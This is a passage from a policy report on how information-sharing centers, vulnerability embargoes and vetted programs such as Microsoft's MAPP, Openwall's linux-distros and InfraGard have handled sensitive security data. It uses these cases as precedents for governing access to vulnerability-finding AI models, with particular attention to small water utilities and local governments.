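The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires groups that advise the federal government to announce their meetings, open them to the public and keep records that anyone can read. These rules are sensible for most subjects, but they make it awkward to discuss the power grid's weak points. So in 2006 the Department of Homeland Security created the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) and exempted it from the act, using a power in the department's founding statute. Under CIPAC, industry councils from each sector could meet agencies in private and give them joint advice.

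The department ended CIPAC in March 2025, during a wider cut to advisory committees. Companies could still meet officials, and the ISACs, which are separate private organizations, kept operating. But the councils could no longer be sure that a joint meeting would stay private. In early 2026 the department was still working on a replacement.

This gap affects AI access more than it affects ordinary warnings. The 2015 Act covers a warning about a malicious server because it is an indicator, but a discussion about whether water utilities should get Mythos before hospitals is advice. That discussion would also reveal which sector thinks itself less able to cope. Comcast employees writing for Aspen Digital want the industry councils and federal agencies to hold this kind of discussion. Without CIPAC or something like it, the councils and agencies would have to do so in public or take a legal risk.

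### A sharing center inside a regulator

The regulator problem is hardest in the electricity sector, because NERC, which runs the sector's sharing center, E-ISAC, also penalizes utilities. It can impose penalties of more than $1 million a day for a single violation of its standards, subject to federal review. In 2019 it announced a $10 million settlement with a power company over 127 violations of its security standards. A utility that reports an intruder to E-ISAC may well be describing the sort of failure that leads to such a penalty.

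NERC deals with this through a code of conduct that forbids E-ISAC staff from passing information about possible violations to the staff of NERC and its regional partners who check compliance. In principle, a utility can therefore tell E-ISAC that an intruder got in through a badly configured remote connection without also reporting a possible violation to the compliance staff.

The separation between E-ISAC and NERC's enforcement staff has some weak points. The head of E-ISAC and the head of enforcement ultimately answer to the same chief executive. An analyst who moves to the compliance side still knows what utilities told them. NERC's standards also require utilities to notify E-ISAC within an hour of deciding that an incident is reportable, and NERC can penalize those that don't.

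Even so, the arrangement seems to work well enough that utilities use it, and many let E-ISAC receive data from sensors on their own networks. They might do so because they trust the code of conduct, or because the warnings are good and they have no better source. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because there is no record of the reports that utilities decide not to send.

Other sectors mostly avoid the problem by keeping regulators out, as FS-ISAC does. This is simpler than an information barrier inside one organization, and members can verify it by checking the membership list.

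### When governments cut the membership

A body with no enforcement role may still have to exclude members to comply with the law of the country where it is based. In May 2019 the US government put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, on a list of companies to which Americans may not export certain technology without a license. FIRST, a nonprofit incorporated in the United States, suspended Huawei that September, citing the change in the export rules.

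Huawei hadn't broken any of the forum's rules. Its equipment remained in phone networks in many countries, and the people who would have to repair flaws in it lost a channel for hearing about them. The suspension may have protected some American technology, but it left everyone who depended on a Huawei router somewhat worse off.

In March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, FIRST suspended all its member teams from Russia and Belarus. The case for this was stronger than in 2019, because members were being asked to share details of attacks with teams from a country that was attacking Ukraine's networks, and some of those teams could not realistically refuse their own government. But the suspension applied to every team in the two countries, whatever it had done, even though Russian banks and hospitals also face criminal attacks.

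Both decisions show that FIRST can exclude members quickly, which a body controlling access to offensive AI would need to do. FIRST did not base either decision on a team's conduct. Governments are likely to treat AI access in the same way, as the export controls on Mythos 5 in June 2026 suggest. A sector center with members in several countries would have to apply such rules even if its members disagreed with them. FS-ISAC, which has members on most continents, could have to give access to a bank in New York and refuse it to a bank elsewhere that pays the same dues under the same contract.

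### Speaking freely to a body that can refuse

The 2015 Act, the separation of information sharing from enforcement inside NERC, and the exclusion of regulators from FS-ISAC are all meant to let members admit their failures without being penalized. But a body that decides who may use an offensive AI model must refuse access to firms with poor security and expel firms that misuse the model, and its best evidence for these decisions is often what the firms themselves have told it.

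Suppose a water utility finds that a contractor has copied its login for the model. The center's advice would be worth $20,000 to the utility, and continued access to the model is worth $500,000. If reporting the theft raises the utility's chance of losing access by more than 4 percentage points, the utility is better off keeping quiet. The center then doesn't get the report it most needs, and neither do the other members, who may employ the same contractor.

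Antitrust law is another difficulty, because the 2015 Act doesn't permit boycotts, and a committee of banks that refuses a rival bank access to a valuable tool could look like one. In 1945 the US Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press, a news agency owned by newspapers, because its rules let members block their competitors from joining. The Court was more lenient in 1985, when it held that an office-supply cooperative's expulsion of a member isn't automatically illegal unless the cooperative has market power or exclusive control of something that competitors need.

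A center that only sends warnings runs a fairly low antitrust risk under that test, since a firm it expels can buy many of the same indicators from a security vendor. A center that controls access to a scarce model runs a much higher risk, which grows with the model's value. One developer choosing its own customers runs far less antitrust risk than competitors choosing together, which is a practical reason to leave the final decision with the developer.

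A developer that hosts the model can also use its own logs as evidence for expelling a member, so the center never has to use a member's confession against them. The logs don't cover what a member does afterward with the flaws the model found, such as storing them carelessly or passing them to a friend.

A center that wanted both to take reports and to decide on access could copy NERC and bar the staff who do one job from talking to the staff who do the other. Centers with no employees could not do this, because it requires separate staff for each job.

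## Why small organizations take part less

Many water utilities have no lawyers and no analyst who could write up an attack, whereas a bank that keeps an attack quiet on its lawyers' advice probably has an analyst who could have reported it. Jake Braun is an organizer of DEF CON Franklin, a project in which volunteer hackers help water systems. In August 2026 he told Cybersecurity Dive about a utility with two employees, one of whom also ran the town's Fourth of July parade. The volunteers could send alerts all day, he said, but "there's nobody to go do anything with it."

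A utility ten times that size may not have a security analyst either. Hill (2026), who manages the drinking water and wastewater systems in Russellville, Alabama, told Congress that 26 employees do all the work for both.

### What happens to an alert

Suppose WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing center, warns its members about a flaw in a program that lets operators control pumps from home. At a large utility, an analyst uses the company's software list to find the four computers that run the program, switches off remote access until there is a patch, and searches the logs for signs that someone has already exploited the flaw.

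At the two-person utility, the operator is out repairing a water main when the alert arrives and reads it that evening. The operator can't easily tell whether the utility uses the affected program, because a contractor set up the control system eight years ago and nobody kept a list of the software. The contractor can come next Thursday and will charge for the visit. Installing the patch means running the pumps by hand for a few hours. Nobody checks whether an intruder has already been in, because nobody there knows how.

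At a small clinic, the alert might go to the office manager, who forwards it to an outside IT company that also looks after thirty other offices. A school district may have a technician, but that person spends the day fixing classroom laptops. Even an early, accurate warning can have no effect in these places.

### Fees, time and skill

The fee is the most visible barrier, but it isn't always large. According to WaterISAC's *Membership* page, a utility serving 3,300 people or fewer pays $125 a year, while the largest combined water and wastewater systems pay $11,800. Through the end of 2026, WaterISAC and the National Rural Water Association, a trade group, are offering a free year to association members that serve fewer than 10,000 people and have not yet joined WaterISAC. Other centers charge more. The lowest fee at MS-ISAC, the center for state and local governments, rose to $1,495 in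 October 2025, which a village council might well refuse to pay.

Staff time can cost more than membership. If a center sends ten alerts a week, and each takes 15 minutes to read and check against the utility's equipment, that is 130 hours a year. At $35 an hour, the time costs $4,550, or 36 times WaterISAC's lowest fee. The cost is about the same for a utility of any size, so it is $4.55 per customer for a utility with 1,000 customers and less than half a cent for one with a million.

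Small utilities also get less for the time they spend, because they own less equipment and so fewer alerts concern them. If one alert in twenty is relevant, the utility in this example spends $175 of an operator's time to find each relevant one. An operator who stops reading them after a month may be acting reasonably.

Small organizations can lack the capacity to use even free help. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* describes a training pilot for water utilities that Microsoft sponsored. The free course covered basics such as passwords and software updates and included a personal coach. Some 113 utilities expressed interest, 72 began and 43 finished. The course was meant to take about six weeks, but most participants needed much longer. When the institute asked participants what might stop them from acting on the training, 26 named a lack of security staff,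 24 a lack of money and 13 a lack of guidance. These utilities had chosen to take part, so the rest of the sector probably has even less capacity.

Small, medium and large systems took part in the pilot in roughly equal numbers and finished at similar rates, which doesn't fit a simple explanation based on size. Larger utilities have more staff, but those people may be just as busy.

### Finding the right body

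An organization with time and money still has to work out which body to join. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry Cybersecurity* (2023), a guide for health organizations, lists 26 sharing bodies, ten specific to health and 16 that cover many sectors. Ten of those 16 are offices or programs of the Department of Homeland Security. The council wrote the guide because many health organizations "don't know where to start."

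It recommends researching the available sources, talking to major vendors, and drawing a flow chart of who will receive, evaluate and act on each warning. This is sensible for a hospital group, but in a clinic with one administrator, the same person would fill every role.

The law also requires less of small organizations. The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) explains that community water systems serving more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, including those to their computers, and prepare emergency plans. Both are voluntary for smaller systems, so their operators may never have had to list the equipment that an alert could refer to. Attackers target small systems too. Reports of cyberattacks on water systems came from at least seven states in July 2026.

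### How many join

The United States has nearly 49,500 community water systems, meaning systems that serve the same homes all year. According to the Congressional Research Service, 81 percent of them serve 3,300 people or fewer, and together these small systems supply only 7 percent of customers. Fewer than 10 percent serve 10,000 people or more, but those supply 84 percent of customers.

WaterISAC (2024) announced in July that it had passed 600 members, over 70 percent of them utilities. That is roughly 430 utilities, or under 1 percent of the number of community water systems. The comparison is rough, because some members handle only wastewater and some may be in other countries. Yet WaterISAC estimated that its members served 231 million Americans, nearly 70 percent of the population, which is possible only if the members are mostly very large.

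Most large systems had not joined either. Even if all 430 utilities served at least 10,000 people, they would be only about a tenth of the systems of that size. WaterISAC has probably grown since then, and 94 organizations joined in the first half of 2024, partly through a partnership with the rural association. But even if its membership had tripled, well over nine in ten American water systems would still not be members.

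Whether this is a serious failure depends on the center's purpose. If the goal is to protect as many people as possible, enrolling the biggest utilities first is efficient. But water systems generally don't connect to each other as electricity networks do, so each one needs its own protection. A city's good defenses don't help a town of 2,000 two hundred miles away when the town's water stops.

### The rise and fall of free membership

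MS-ISAC came much closer to reaching everyone, because the federal government funded it for more than 20 years and membership was free. Any state, city, school district, public hospital or public utility could join. Cybersecurity Dive reported in October 2025 that the Department of Homeland Security's agreement with MS-ISAC's parent nonprofit, the Center for Internet Security, was worth $48.5 million a year by early 2025. MS-ISAC had 18,574 members when the federal money ended, so the agreement cost about $2,600 per member per year.

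MS-ISAC gave its members more than warnings. Analysts at a round-the-clock operations center helped members under attack. Sensors monitored network traffic for intruders, and some members had federally funded software that detected attacks on their computers. MS-ISAC also ran a service that blocked malicious web domains, offered yearly security assessments and hosted online forums.

The Trump administration called much of this redundant and withdrew the money in stages:

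- In February 2025 it took back about $1 million, which in effect closed a subgroup for election security.
- In March it cut another $10 million. According to the Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ*, this ended payment for ten categories of work, including threat analysis, incident response and help for new members. The nonprofit began spending about $1 million a month of its own to keep these going.
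- In August it barred state and local governments from spending federal cybersecurity grants on MS-ISAC membership.
- On September 30 it let the rest of the agreement expire.

CISA said it had "transitioned to a new model" of grants, free services and tools, according to Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025). It already offered vulnerability scans, phishing tests and regional advisers. But one CISA employee told Cybersecurity Dive that the agency had nothing new to replace MS-ISAC's free services. Robert Beach, a member of MS-ISAC's executive committee, said that over 90 percent of the state and local threat intelligence CISA distributed came from MS-ISAC. Beach was defending his own organization, but if the figure is even roughly right, CISA and MS-ISAC were doing different work.

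By mid-June 2026 MS-ISAC had 5,618 members, 70 percent fewer than before, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026). These were 21 states, two territories, about 2,700 local bodies that had joined individually, and 2,895 more covered by 15 states that had paid for all their local bodies. When Washington State left because of a budget deficit, nearly 500 local bodies lost their coverage. Kentucky left because it didn't think membership was worth the price, which gives some support to the administration's view.

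The membership figures probably exaggerate the damage. Free services attract members who sign up and never return, and when MS-ISAC started removing members that hadn't paid, it began with those that used few of its services. It was still receiving data from about 400,000 computers and other devices and nearly 1,100 network sensors, only slightly fewer than before. However, thousands of local governments had neither paid nor cancelled at that point, and some of their equipment may still have been connected, so MS-ISAC could receive less data as it cuts them off.

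Small governments cannot replace the federal money with fees. MS-ISAC had 1,592 members in its lowest tier, for members with budgets under $25 million, and it subsidized 254 of them. If all 1,592 paid the full $1,495 fee, they would bring in $2.4 million, or 5 percent of the old federal agreement.

The Center for Internet Security has tried to keep nonmembers connected to MS-ISAC. Small governments can apply for a free first year, and a free program called MS-ISAC Connect lets any of them attend events and talk to peers, according to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026). Nonmembers can read MS-ISAC's finished threat reports about two weeks after members do.

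The nonprofit Center for Internet Security also cut staff at MS-ISAC. Its *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* maintains that automation and fewer requests from the federal government have made up for the loss. That may be true of the reports, which software can help write. It seems less likely to be true of the help for new members, who now get a self-guided website tour instead of a welcome session with a person. Towns without IT staff probably needed those sessions most.

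A town that saves $1,495 by leaving could pay more for its cyber insurance, because insurers consider membership and outside help with incidents when they sell coverage.

Some public money is coming back. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner proposed restoring MS-ISAC's annual funding, as reported in GovTech's *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC* (2026). The following month FEMA, which runs the grants, relaxed its ban. Governments could use grants to buy individual services from a membership organization, but not to pay a fee that bundled them, according to SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026). The Center for Internet Security has also announced, in *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*, that grants can now go toward membership, so FEMA may have relaxed the rule further. The grant program also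 needs renewing, and technology officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee were lobbying for that in November, according to StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026).

MS-ISAC had 15 statewide memberships in June and 16 by November (National Association of Counties, *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut*, 2026). The collapse in state memberships seems to have stopped, though the center is much smaller than it was.

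### Protection that needs no analyst

Blocking malicious domains is probably the best example of a service that suits a small member. When somebody clicks on a link, their computer looks up the website's internet address in a directory service called DNS. A town can switch its computers to a protective DNS service, which checks each website name against a list of known malicious domains and blocks any that match. The town changes a setting once, and after that an employee who clicks on a link in a fake payroll notice may get an error page, without anyone having to read an alert.

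The service's usefulness depends on the quality of its list, and such lists often repeat what a large company already blocks. But a town with no other defenses gains more from the same list than a bank does. Domain blocking doesn't stop an attacker who uses a stolen password or connects directly to a pump controller exposed to the internet.

Managed detection and response covers more. A security company installs software on the customer's computers, and its analysts watch for signs of an attack. *Multiply Endpoint Security's Force at Your Public Utility* describes one such service, which the Center for Internet Security sells and its operations center runs day and night. DEF CON Franklin is paying five companies to provide theirs free to water utilities that serve fewer than 10,000 people. The results go to a new Water Watch Center run by the rural water association, which plans to remove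 names and pass the information to WaterISAC. Small utilities would then contribute without writing reports.

In the Franklin scheme, the vendor sends the utility an alert and a report on the problem, and the utility either fixes it or asks for a volunteer. If the two-person utility had to fix the problem itself, it would face the same difficulty as before, only at a later step. The volunteers therefore matter as much as the software. They also connect the utilities to the service, which Braun said was one of the most expensive parts.

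The center opened in August 2026. By late November it was helping utilities in 26 states (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*), and more than 100 systems had contacted it (Teale, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*). That is a quick start for a new organization, but 100 systems is about 0.2 percent of the roughly 45,000 small enough to qualify. Grants fund the center, and Braun expects that the federal government will eventually have to pay.

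Trade associations seem to be the best recruiters. The Cyber Readiness Institute called more than 1,000 utilities to recruit for its training pilot, but the calls brought in only a handful of participants. Over half of the utilities that came through associations finished the course, compared with a third of the others. This fits what participants said about relying on trusted groups to tell them which offers were worth their time, though the associations may simply have reached better-organized utilities.

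States can also pay for local bodies to join. Fifteen state payments brought 2,895 local bodies into MS-ISAC, an average of 193 per payment, and spared each town from buying its own membership. But a single state budget decision can remove all of a state's local members, as happened in Washington.

None of this shows that small organizations with these services suffer fewer break-ins. Nobody appears to have compared towns that block malicious domains with similar towns that don't. The main argument for automatic protection is that it removes the steps where warnings fail.

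### Doing the work for small members

A body that wants to protect small members has to do work that it would leave to a large bank to do for itself. It should keep a list of each member's equipment so that it can send one relevant message a month instead of ten a week. It should block the attacks it can without asking the member first, and be able to send someone to fix a problem when needed. It also has to help members sign up, because an organization without IT staff may not be able to register through a web portal by itself.

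Sending technicians costs more than sending email, but it may still be affordable. Giving each of the 45,000 smaller water systems two days of a technician's time a year would take 90,000 days, or about 410 full-time technicians. At $150,000 each with overheads, they would cost about $61 million a year before travel, somewhat more than the old MS-ISAC agreement. Two days would cover only the basics, and the estimate leaves out clinics, schools and towns. The rural water association already sends traveling experts, called circuit riders, to help small systems with their operations, and the Cyber Readiness Institute suggested adding security to their job.

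Small members cannot pay for this themselves, so they need outside funding, and a yearly grant is a poor source. A utility that relies on an outside body for monitoring and loses the service when the money runs out may be worse off than before, because it had less reason to develop its own skills.

Small organizations need even more help when they get access to an AI model that finds vulnerabilities. The training and hands-on help in MS-ISAC's pilot with OpenAI are a better start than access alone. But if a model finds 30 flaws in a small utility's control system, the operator has 30 more repairs to make, and the body that arranges the access should also arrange for someone to make them.

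## How vetted groups have handled dangerous material

A list of 30 unrepaired flaws in a utility's control system would help an attacker as much as it would help the operator. Software companies and response teams have shared such material with selected outsiders for decades, because several companies often have to prepare repairs before anyone can safely announce a flaw. Their record is the closest precedent for limiting access to an AI model that finds flaws.

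### Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft releases most of its patches on one Tuesday a month. Attackers study the patches to find the flaws they fix, then target computers that haven't been updated. Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), Microsoft gives security vendors details of the flaws beforehand so that their products can block attacks as soon as the patches are out.

According to Microsoft's *IRL* (2012), an interview with one of its security staff, partners got a technical write-up of each vulnerability and step-by-step instructions for examining the files or network traffic involved. Partners today sometimes also get proof-of-concept code, which shows that a flaw can be exploited and would save an attacker much of the work.

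Microsoft decides who joins MAPP "in its sole discretion," according to its *MAPP Criteria*. Under the rules in Microsoft's current FAQ, a member must sign a non-disclosure agreement, sell products that protect Microsoft's customers, and show that it can keep the data safe. Firms that sell attack tools can't join, even if their customers use the tools only to test their own defenses. Incident responders and CERTs that don't meet the criteria can apply to a separate program, which supplies lists of malicious web addresses and known-safe files but not the early vulnerability details.

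Ten days after each release, members must also comment on the information they received. After 30 days, they must list the flaws they built protections for and send data on how those protections performed. Microsoft therefore knows much more about how members use its warnings than FS-ISAC knows about how its members use its alerts. But a member could meet these reporting requirements and still pass the details to someone else.

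One MAPP member did break its promise of secrecy. In March 2012, shortly after Microsoft patched a serious Windows flaw, proof-of-concept code for it appeared online. Microsoft's *Proof of Concept Code Available for MS12-020* (2012) acknowledged that the code seemed to match what MAPP partners had received. The researcher who found the flaw had sent his work to the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities and reports them to vendors. The initiative denied leaking anything. According to SecurityWeek, the published code contained markers that Microsoft's own security team used. Microsoft's *MAPP Update* (2012) named a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, as having breached its agreement. Microsoft expelled the firm and tightened its controls.

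This leak was unusually easy to notice because somebody posted the code where anyone could compare it with the original. If a member had secretly given the code to a spy agency, Microsoft would have had nothing to compare. An existing patch limited the damage, but expelling DPTech did not protect people who hadn't installed the patch.

### A suspected leak in 2025

In July 2025, hackers broke into dozens of government agencies and companies through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents inside an organization. Microsoft had told MAPP members about the flaws on June 24, July 3 and July 7. It first saw attempts to exploit them on July 7, the day before it released patches. Some experts thought the most likely explanation was that a member had misused the information, according to teiss' *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*. Microsoft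 investigated a possible leak but has not publicly named any member as responsible, and Beijing denied any part in the hacking.

The timing is a fair reason for suspicion. If the attackers had found the flaws themselves and were equally likely to start on any day of the year, there would be about a 4 percent chance that they would start in the two weeks between the first notice and the patches. But the source could also have been anyone else who knew of the flaws early, such as Microsoft's own staff or the people who reported them. Microsoft also patches more than a thousand flaws a year, so attacks on a few of them will begin just before the patch by coincidence.

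Microsoft restricted access anyway. The change covers members in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments," a spokesperson told Bloomberg, as Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reported. About a dozen Chinese firms belonged to MAPP at the time. Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here* reported that they would get a general written description when the patches came out, and no proof-of-concept code. The current rules are slightly more generous and divide members into four tiers:

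| Tier | Notice before the patches | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours, general information only | Firms that must report vulnerabilities to a government |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Other new members |
| ANS | 5 days | Experienced members that share threat data |
| Validate | By invitation | Highly trusted members that test Microsoft's guidance |

The title of FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank, overstates the change, since the Chinese firms still receive some information.

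Microsoft's new limit addresses a problem that vetting can't solve. Chinese law may require even an honest vendor to tell the government what it learns, and a contract with Microsoft can't override that duty. Microsoft therefore didn't need to prove a leak before acting. The limit also harms firms that may have done nothing wrong, and their customers probably get protection later.

### Embargoes among Linux distributors

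Many organizations package and maintain their own versions of the Linux operating system, called distributions. A flaw in the shared code can affect nearly all of them, so whoever finds it has to warn several competitors at once without alerting attackers. The usual solution is an embargo, a period in which only selected parties know about the flaw while they prepare a fix.

The security project Openwall runs a mailing list called linux-distros for this purpose. It has 20 members, including Debian, Red Hat, Ubuntu and Amazon's distribution. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* gives the rules:

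- An embargo can last 14 days at most, and Openwall prefers less than seven.
- Members may use the information only to fix the flaw for their users or, in rare cases, to protect their own essential systems.
- They may tell only the colleagues who need it for that work. They can't tell the rest of the company, or send customers an unexplained fix.
- A member that leaks something must tell the list and the person who reported the flaw immediately, then investigate and explain how it will prevent another leak.
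- When the embargo ends, the person who reported the flaw must publish enough detail for outsiders to fix it too. Openwall may also publish the private messages.

To join, a distribution must have a public record, at least a year long, of fixing security flaws within ten days of public disclosure. Openwall reasons that users of a slower distribution would gain little from an extra week's notice. A current member or a longtime participant in the public discussion must vouch for the applicant, and the community debates the application in public. These requirements test an applicant's record, which anyone can check, whereas a bank's license shows only what kind of organization it is. Openwall also expects members to share the work. Amazon, for example, watches public channels for leaks, and Ubuntu reviews proposed patches.

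The short limit is deliberate. In a 2012 message, *distros & linux-distros embargo period and message format*, the list's founder, who uses the name Solar Designer, argued that with a lower maximum, companies that finished early wouldn't have to hold back their fixes while others caught up, and there would be less time for a leak or for somebody else to find the same flaw. A developer at one distribution objected that a week was very little time to prepare and test an update.

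Most embargoes are short. Openwall (2026) recorded 79 reports in 2025, with a median of 6.99 days before publication. It recorded 139 in the first ten months of 2026, more than twice as many per month, with a median of 6.73 days. A few ran far past the limit. The longest lasted almost 58 days, but the message that made it public called the original report "AI slop," so the delay probably hurt nobody. Nobody can tell from these figures whether a member secretly used something it learned.

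CERT/CC, the modern name of the first CERT at Carnegie Mellon, handles a wider range of products and allows more time. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it publishes a vulnerability 45 days after receiving the report, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing a technical standard. Before publication, it tells trusted people who can help with the solution, sometimes including operators of critical infrastructure that it believes to be at risk.

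Art Manion, who managed vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC, told the US Senate that in tens of thousands of cases over 30 years, he knew of only "a few leaks" by organizations that CERT/CC had privately notified (*Written Testimony of Art Manion*, 2018). Manion was describing his own organization, and he could count only the leaks that came to light. Even so, this is the best long-run figure available, and it suggests that most people who receive such secrets keep them for a few weeks.

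### When somebody else finds the same flaw

An embargo can fail even if every member keeps the secret. Suppose that each day there is a 0.5 percent chance that an outsider finds the same flaw. Over $T$ days, the chance that somebody does is

$$1 - 0.995^{\,T}$$

A daily chance of 0.5 percent comes to 7 percent over 14 days, 20 percent over 45 and 36 percent over 90. If AI tools raise the daily chance to 5 percent, the chance is 51 percent over 14 days and 99 percent over 90. These rates are invented, but the comparison shows why a deadline that worked well in 2018 may not work now.

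In 2026 the embargo on a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag failed. Hyunwoo Kim reported the flaw privately to the maintainers on April 30. Nine hours later another researcher independently reported part of the same problem, according to jefftk's *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*. Kim's report went to the Linux distributors' list on May 7 with a planned five-day embargo, but the flaw was public in less than four hours because an outsider had published an exploit. No patch existed at that point, according to The Record's *Dirty Frag*, but AlmaLinux and Ubuntu had published patches and mitigations by the next day.

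The Record did not identify the outsider, but Open Source For You's *Public Linux Code Commits Trigger Early Dirty Frag Disclosure* named a developer called Trevor, who had worked out the vulnerability from public changes to the Linux code. If that account is right, no member of the list broke a rule.

Open-source projects have responded differently to vulnerability reports from researchers using AI. Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, described a "seemingly unending deluge" of these reports and questioned whether embargoes still made sense for flaws found this way. The Linux kernel's developers now immediately disclose reports that seem to be AI-generated, reasoning that attackers can find the same flaws with the same tools. GNOME (2026), which makes desktop software for Linux, called this "pretty extreme" and unkind to maintainers who might feel pressed to drop everything.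 It cut its own disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for reports from August 1. In *Revised disclosure delay*, CPANSec, the security group for the Perl programming language, sees opinion moving toward 14 days.

Publishing at once is fairer to users who can protect themselves, but it is hard on users of a project run by one volunteer. It would also be hard on a two-person water utility, which needs the extra weeks that large companies can do without.

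### Spectre and Meltdown

Spectre and Meltdown are flaws in processor design that can let one program read another's private data. Researchers reported them to chip makers in June 2017. Because the flaws affected nearly every modern computer, the embargo had to cover many more companies and last much longer than embargoes on the Linux list.

Google's security research team, Project Zero, set the date for disclosing the Meltdown and Spectre flaws after consulting the affected companies. It normally allows 90 days but extended the deadline to January 9, 2018, because the repairs were complicated, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*. Each company also had some say over which of its customers to tell. Arm, a chip designer, learned of the flaws in June and told some customers within ten days. Intel warned the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba,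 as well as Microsoft and Amazon, according to Digital Trends.

The US government was mostly left out. Among the companies that senators questioned, only IBM reported contacting the government before publication, and none asked CERT/CC for help with coordination, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy* (2018). Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018) quotes Senator Maggie Hassan calling the delay "troubling." The fear was that Beijing had learned of the flaws from Chinese companies before Washington did. This was possible, but none of these accounts shows that it happened. Intel said it had planned to brief the government before January 9, but the news came out before it could.

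Smaller cloud providers were also excluded and learned about the flaws from the news, while the largest internet companies had at least 60 days' notice, according to Digital Journal. Theo de Raadt, who leads OpenBSD, called this "selective disclosure." DatacenterDynamics' *Cloud companies come together to tackle Meltdown and Spectre* reported that DigitalOcean, Linode, OVH and three other providers then formed a group to coordinate their response. These companies created their own information-sharing body because the embargo had excluded them. An employee of one small provider told a panel that "no one died" and that the provider had kept its sites up by making them read-only, according to LWN.

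The Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws became public early because of the work to fix them. Linux developers work in public, and they were making large, hurried changes with little explanation. One observer noted that a change had "all the markings of a security patch" (quoted in Willison, 2018, *14th January 2018*). Outsiders worked out the rest, and the companies published on January 3, six days earlier than planned. Nobody seems to have broken an agreement, and there were no penalties.

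Willison reasonably found it remarkable that so many people had kept the secret for so long. It lasted for all but the last week of its planned seven months, which is some evidence that long embargoes can hold. But Manion testified that public hints had begun to appear in November, and a spy agency could have followed them as easily as the observers who spoke up.

Early publication caught many organizations unprepared. Some of the updates that followed made computers unstable or stopped them from starting, and one update for Windows 7 accidentally let any user take complete control of the machine. Manion blamed these faults on the complexity of the problem and, in some cases, the lack of time. He thought the process was reasonably successful but that it put too much weight on secrecy.

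Manion also described an order for telling people about a flaw. The companies that can fix it come first, followed by those that build on their products. Response teams, ISACs and operators of critical infrastructure come last, and hear about it only in the rare cases that affect them acutely. Under this approach, most sector centers would never hear about an embargoed flaw, because their members can't write the patch. AI access is different because a hospital can use a model to look for weaknesses in its own network, but choosing members by their ability to act on the information would still favor large ones over small ones.

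### An impostor in the FBI's network

InfraGard is a partnership between the FBI and people who work in critical infrastructure, such as security managers and company executives. The FBI vets applicants. Members get threat information and briefings, and can find and message each other through an online portal.

In December 2022 the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that someone was offering the network's member list for sale on a criminal forum. The seller claimed to have records of more than 80,000 members and wanted $50,000. Much of what Krebs learned about the break-in came from the seller, who described applying in November as the chief executive of a large American financial company, using that person's real details and phone number but an email address the seller controlled. The network approved the application in early December. Its portal required a second proof of identity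 at login, but it could send the code by email.

The executive told Krebs that the FBI had never been in touch about the application. If so, the vetting established that the executive was a suitable member, but not that the executive had applied. One call to the executive's office would probably have exposed the fraud. A sector center that already knows the right contact at a member bank is well placed to make that call, but the check works only if staff make it for every application.

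Once inside, the impostor could copy member records in bulk, a failure unrelated to vetting. A cap on how many records one account could view would have limited the loss. The FBI confirmed that it was looking into a potentially false account, but the public learned of the theft because the thief advertised it, which a foreign intelligence service would not have done.

The records were less sensitive than one would expect from the seller's price, since only about half included an email address and most lacked dates of birth and Social Security numbers. In October 2024, Brazilian police arrested a man they suspected of being the seller, but the list could not be retrieved.

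### What an owner can take back

InfraGard's portal, like a hosted AI model, gave people access through accounts that the owner could close at any time. But closing an account could not recover the member list that the impostor had copied. Expelling DPTech likewise stopped it from receiving the next month's flaw details from Microsoft, but the firm kept everything it already had.

The harm from a leaked copy can still end, and how soon depends on what the copy contains. Details of a flaw become useless to attackers as people install the patch, which takes days at a well-run bank and perhaps years at a small water utility. Names and phone numbers stay useful until people change jobs. A stolen copy of a capable AI model would be much worse than either, because its holder could keep finding new flaws after everyone had fixed the old ones, and no developer could switch it off.

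Closing an impostor's account on a hosted model would only partly limit the damage. If the impostor finds three flaws a day for ten days before the developer notices, closing the account prevents further discoveries, but the impostor keeps the 30 already made. The developer's logs should show what those flaws were, so it can warn the software's makers and ask for urgent patches. Microsoft couldn't do the equivalent in 2025 because it didn't know whether anyone had leaked, let alone to whom. The developer loses this advantage if a sector center passes the model's findings to members as ordinary files, because it then sees only the center's account.

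Expulsion is also a weak threat to the people who pose the most danger. A security vendor has reason to follow the rules because it wants next month's warnings from Microsoft, and a Linux distributor that lost its place on the list would look bad to its customers. But an impostor expects to lose the account eventually and takes as much as possible first, and a spy inside a legitimate company has little reason to care about the company's membership. Limits on what each account can take and quick detection of misuse offer better protection against both than a penalty does.

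## How access to cyber-capable AI models is decided now

As of December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI host their strongest cyber models themselves or through cloud partners, and they decide who gets an account. The US government takes part in some of these decisions, and information-sharing bodies take part in very few.

### Project Glasswing

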